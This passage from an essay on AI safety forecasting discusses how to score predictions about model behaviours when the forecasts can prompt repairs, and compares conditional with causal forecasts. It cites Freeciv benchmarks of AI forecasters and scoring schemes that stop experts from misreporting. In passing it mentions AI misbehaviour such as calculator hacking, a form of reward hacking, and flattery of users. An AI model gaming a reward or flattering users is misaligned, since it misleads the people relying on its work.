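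The baseline does better on average whenever fewer than 30.5 per cent of the behaviours appear, the midpoint between 1 and 60. If repairs always work and the team chooses which behaviours to fix at random, fixing about half of them is enough for the baseline to do better.

When a forecast can prompt a repair, sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose a behaviour has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if nobody acts and a 2 per cent chance after a repair, and the team repairs anything with a forecast of 20 per cent or more. A forecast of 60 per cent leads to a repair, which lowers the chance to 2 per cent, but a forecast of 2 per cent leads to no repair, so the chance stays at 60 per cent. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome, and notes that in some situations of this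 kind no correct forecast exists. Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be useless. If the team decided by lottery, with a chance of repair equal to the forecast, the correct forecast would be 38 per cent, which describes neither the repaired model nor the unrepaired one.

The remedy in that paper is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each condition. Its example is the UN climate panel's temperature forecasts for different levels of air pollution. The expert would say "60 per cent without a repair, 2 per cent with one". Afterwards, though, people can observe the outcome only for the condition that occurred.

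### Three ways to check a warning

The easiest approach is to ask for a forecast conditional on no repair, and to cancel the question if somebody makes one. In the example, this cancels all ten questions. That is fairer to the expert than a score of 0.36, but her best warnings do not count towards her record. Cancelling also removes the penalty for exaggeration. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this problem in markets where experts bet on the results of several options. Bets on the options not taken are void, so experts can manipulate them without losing money. Similarly, a researcher who believes the probability is 10 per cent can say 60, get the behaviour repaired and never have the forecast checked. It would be unethical to leave a dangerous behaviour in a released model just to keep the question open.

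The team can also save a copy of the model before the repair and test it. If the team runs the copy on recent conversations with the usual grader, all ten questions get an answer, and the expert can expect her 0.24. The team pays for computing time and for keeping a model with known faults secure. The test has no real users, so the outcome becomes a rate in replayed conversations. OpenAI's replay procedure underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so forecasters need to know in advance that they are predicting the replay. Giving the faulty copy to the public to measure a real rate would be unethical if the behaviour could hurt anyone. If the copy can send messages or edit files, it should have only simulated tools.

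A saved copy also becomes outdated if the developer keeps training the model, because it then differs from the released version in more than the repair. The team can instead build a test version that has all the later training but lacks some of the repairs. A single version without any of the ten repairs would cover all ten cases at once, but one fault may hide another. Separate versions avoid this problem, but the team may have the resources to build only two or three. It should then draw lots to decide which repairs to leave out, because staff who chose for themselves would probably pick the behaviours that worried them least.

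This approach requires extra training runs and gives few results. If the expert is right that each behaviour has a 60 per cent chance of appearing, and the team tests two, there is still a 16 per cent chance that neither appears. The test version should stay inside the company. Giving it to randomly chosen real users might be acceptable for a behaviour like needless requests for confirmation, but not for bad advice about self-harm.

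### Conditional and causal forecasts

Drawing lots also matters because a forecast for cases that staff happen to leave unrepaired differs from a forecast of what would happen if they stopped making repairs. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, write the first, conditional kind as P(Y | X), the chance of Y in cases where X occurs, and the second, causal kind as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone makes X happen.

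For example, suppose a team suspects that a model may show 100 behaviours. Half have deep causes in the training and an 80 per cent chance of appearing, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. A repair halves the chance in either group. The team can partly tell the groups apart, so it repairs 40 behaviours from the first group and 10 from the second.

| Behaviours that appear | Deep-rooted | Others | Total |
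|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 16 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Left alone | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A forecaster who says "32 per cent if nobody repairs it" has answered the conditional question correctly. The answer to the causal question is 50 per cent, the share of behaviours that would appear if the team stopped making repairs altogether. Anyone who compared the two totals in the table would conclude that repairs were useless, although they halve the risk every time. If repairs were assigned by lottery, both groups would be equally likely to go unrepaired, and the conditional and causal answers would agree.

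The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The forecast could be correct just because a bad economy would help them win, so it wouldn't show whether voting for them harms the economy.

### How well AI forecasters handle such questions

A language model can cheaply answer hundreds of "what if we repaired this?" questions, and *Astral Codex Ten* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Conditional questions seem to be harder for them. The blog, relying on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute tested this around 2025 and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. In 2026 the staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters,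 but they wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The evidence is second-hand, without published figures, and the institute is working on a proper benchmark.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. Lee and colleagues at the institute avoid this problem by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They copy a saved game, change one thing, continue playing and score the forecasts against what happens. A safety team could similarly test a saved model with and without a fix.

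In two pilots, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the main comparison forecast better on average when told about the change, but the gains were small, from 0.013 to 0.062. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but it worsened to 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if", though 0.360 is worse than even odds would score. They describe the pilots as demonstrations only.

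Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with the same game. They edited saved games in eleven ways, for example by changing a treasury or one civilisation's attitude to another, and asked eleven language models to predict the effects. Each edited game had an unedited rerun for comparison and a placebo version, with an edit that should make almost no difference. Their score for predicted effects is a skill score with "no effect" as the baseline:

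> 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

In the standard test, all eleven models scored below 0, which means they did worse than the baseline. Nine scored below −0.3. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60, so its errors were roughly 1.6 times as large as the effects it was predicting.

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. Their main fault was overreaction, since they changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit. Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't carry over to predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was best at predicting how unedited games would develop, but it scored −0.25 on effects, and seven other models beat it on direction.

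Because the game includes chance events, Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster with complete knowledge of its state and rules would score only about 0.39. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from other games, which raised its score to 0.13. Knowing how a change works therefore seems to help a lot, and safety staff may have that kind of knowledge about a repair. But the study included no human forecasters, and a strategy game is very different from a training run. For now, a team that asks a language model how much a repair will help should compare the answer with a baseline of "no effect".

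### Choosing between two repairs

So far the expert has only predicted what would happen. If her forecasts also determine which option the team takes, she may be able to improve her score by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The same can happen when a team chooses between two repairs.

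Suppose a baseline gives repair A a 70 per cent chance of working and repair B a 50 per cent chance. The expert agrees about B but believes A has only a 30 per cent chance. The team will use whichever repair she rates higher. The team then gives her a reward equal to the baseline's Brier score minus hers, for that repair only.

If she is honest, the team uses B. Her forecast for B is the same as the baseline's, so her reward is zero. If she keeps her forecast for A but claims that B has only a 10 per cent chance, the team uses A, where her forecast is better than the baseline's. Her expected reward is (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16. The team gets the worse repair, and because nobody tries B, nobody finds out that she lied about it.

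A different scoring formula can't solve this while the team always takes the option with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm first proved a version of this result in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates it as a warning that conditional forecasts stop a prediction from making itself false but give the forecaster a way to influence the decision. If two experts disagree only about an option that the team will never take, any given report earns them both the same expected score, so no rule can make honesty the single best policy for both.

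Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honest incentives in two steps.

1. The team chooses at random, giving every option some chance. For instance, it might use the higher-rated repair 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent of the time.
2. It divides the expert's reward by the probability of the option it took. A reward on the unlikely repair therefore counts ten times.

The probabilities then cancel out. If the team takes option a with probability π(a), the expert's expected reward is

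> Σ π(a) × [expected reward on a / π(a)] = Σ expected reward on a

This is what she would get if the team tried every option and scored her on all of them, so she can't gain by changing the team's choice. In the example, lying about B now lowers her score by 0.16, because her false forecast is worse than the baseline's by (0.5 − 0.1)².

| Expected reward | Scored only on the repair used | Random choice, reward divided by probability |
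|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 30%, B 50%) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lying (A 30%, B 10%) | 0.16 | 0 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who marks only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

The method sometimes requires the team to use the repair it thinks is worse. With a 10 per cent lottery, the overall chance of success falls from 50 to 48 per cent. Making the lottery rarer reduces this loss but makes the rewards more erratic. When the team uses A, the honest expert's reward before division is +0.4 if A fails and −0.4 if it works. Dividing by 10 per cent turns these into +4 and −4, and dividing by 1 per cent turns them into +40 and −40. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that the worst-case payout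 has no limit as the probability of an option approaches zero.

A lottery would be unethical for the release decision itself, because a company that believes a model is dangerous shouldn't release it 1 per cent of the time to encourage honest forecasts. For repairs, a lottery is often unnecessary, because the team can try both options in a test environment and score both forecasts. A lottery makes most sense when testing is expensive and neither option would harm anyone.

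Alternatively, the team can ask one expert which repair to use and reward her if it works. She then has every reason to recommend B. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that such schemes can work without a lottery for a broad range of goals. But a recommendation contains no probabilities, so the team can't compare it with a statistical baseline.

### Reasons to overstate a danger

All this assumes that the expert cares only about her score. Safety staff also care about what the company does, and a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. People will ask why a researcher stayed silent if users come to harm, but they may not notice that she raised a false alarm if the team acts to prevent a behaviour that would never have appeared.

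Proper scoring does little to stop small exaggerations. Suppose the team repairs any problem forecast at 10 per cent or more, and a researcher wants a repair but believes the probability is only 8 per cent. Reporting 10 per cent worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0004 (0.02²). *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for people with a stake in the decision. One such rule, which Chen, Kash and colleagues credit to Boutilier, compensates the expert for whatever she loses when the decision goes against her wishes. A company could use this to offset a bonus that depends on the release date, but it can hardly compensate a researcher for her fear that strangers will be hurt.

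Penalising consistent overestimates, as Chan suggests, takes a long record. Suppose an expert gives a 30 per cent chance to behaviours that really have a 10 per cent chance. After ten predictions, one will typically have come true instead of three, but a calibrated forecaster would get a result that low by luck about 15 per cent of the time. After 50 predictions, five instead of 15 would be convincing, because a result that low would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. The count must leave out repaired behaviours or use tests of the unrepaired model. Otherwise, an expert who correctly gave ten behaviours a 60 per cent chance will seem to overestimate more than anyone else on the team, because the repairs kept those behaviours from appearing.

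Chan's other suggestion, to judge the reasoning as well as the number, works even when a fix has prevented the predicted behaviour. If a researcher predicts flattery because the training rewards replies that users like, colleagues can check whether it rewards such replies. But a persuasive explanation can accompany a bad forecast, and a good forecaster may be unable to explain a hunch. Reviewers will also find it hard to judge the reasoning fairly once they know the outcome, so they should grade it before the results arrive. They should report this grade separately from the forecast's score.

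### Putting the costs into the threshold

The cleaner solution, as with predicted rates, is to put the caution into the release threshold. Suppose a two-week delay for a repair costs the company and its users 1 unit, and releasing a model with some harmful behaviour costs 25 units. If the repair always works, the team should delay when

> probability × 25 > 1

that is, when the probability is above 4 per cent. At 8 per cent, releasing the model has an expected cost of 2 units, so the delay is worthwhile. At 3 per cent, the expected cost is 0.75 and the team should go ahead. A forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate, because the threshold already treats a missed danger as 25 times as costly as a delay.

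If she exaggerates anyway, the caution counts twice. Suppose she believes the probability is 2 per cent but reports 6 per cent to be safe. The team then accepts a delay that loses 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. If several researchers each add a private safety margin, the manager can't separate the evidence in any forecast from the caution.

Few repairs work perfectly, so the team also needs a causal forecast of how much this one would help. If it would lower the probability from 8 to 5 per cent, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.03 × 25, or 0.75 units. That is less than the loss from the delay, even though 8 per cent is well above the original threshold. In that case, the team should look for a better repair or reconsider whether to release the model at all.

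Thresholds are hardest to use for the worst dangers. If a harm would be 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for delaying the release is a probability of 0.01 per cent. If a forecaster says 0.005 per cent when the true probability is 0.05 per cent, the release would go ahead, and it would take thousands of similar cases to reveal her mistake. No safety team will have that many, so for such harms it has to rely on direct tests of the model and on the quality of the argument.
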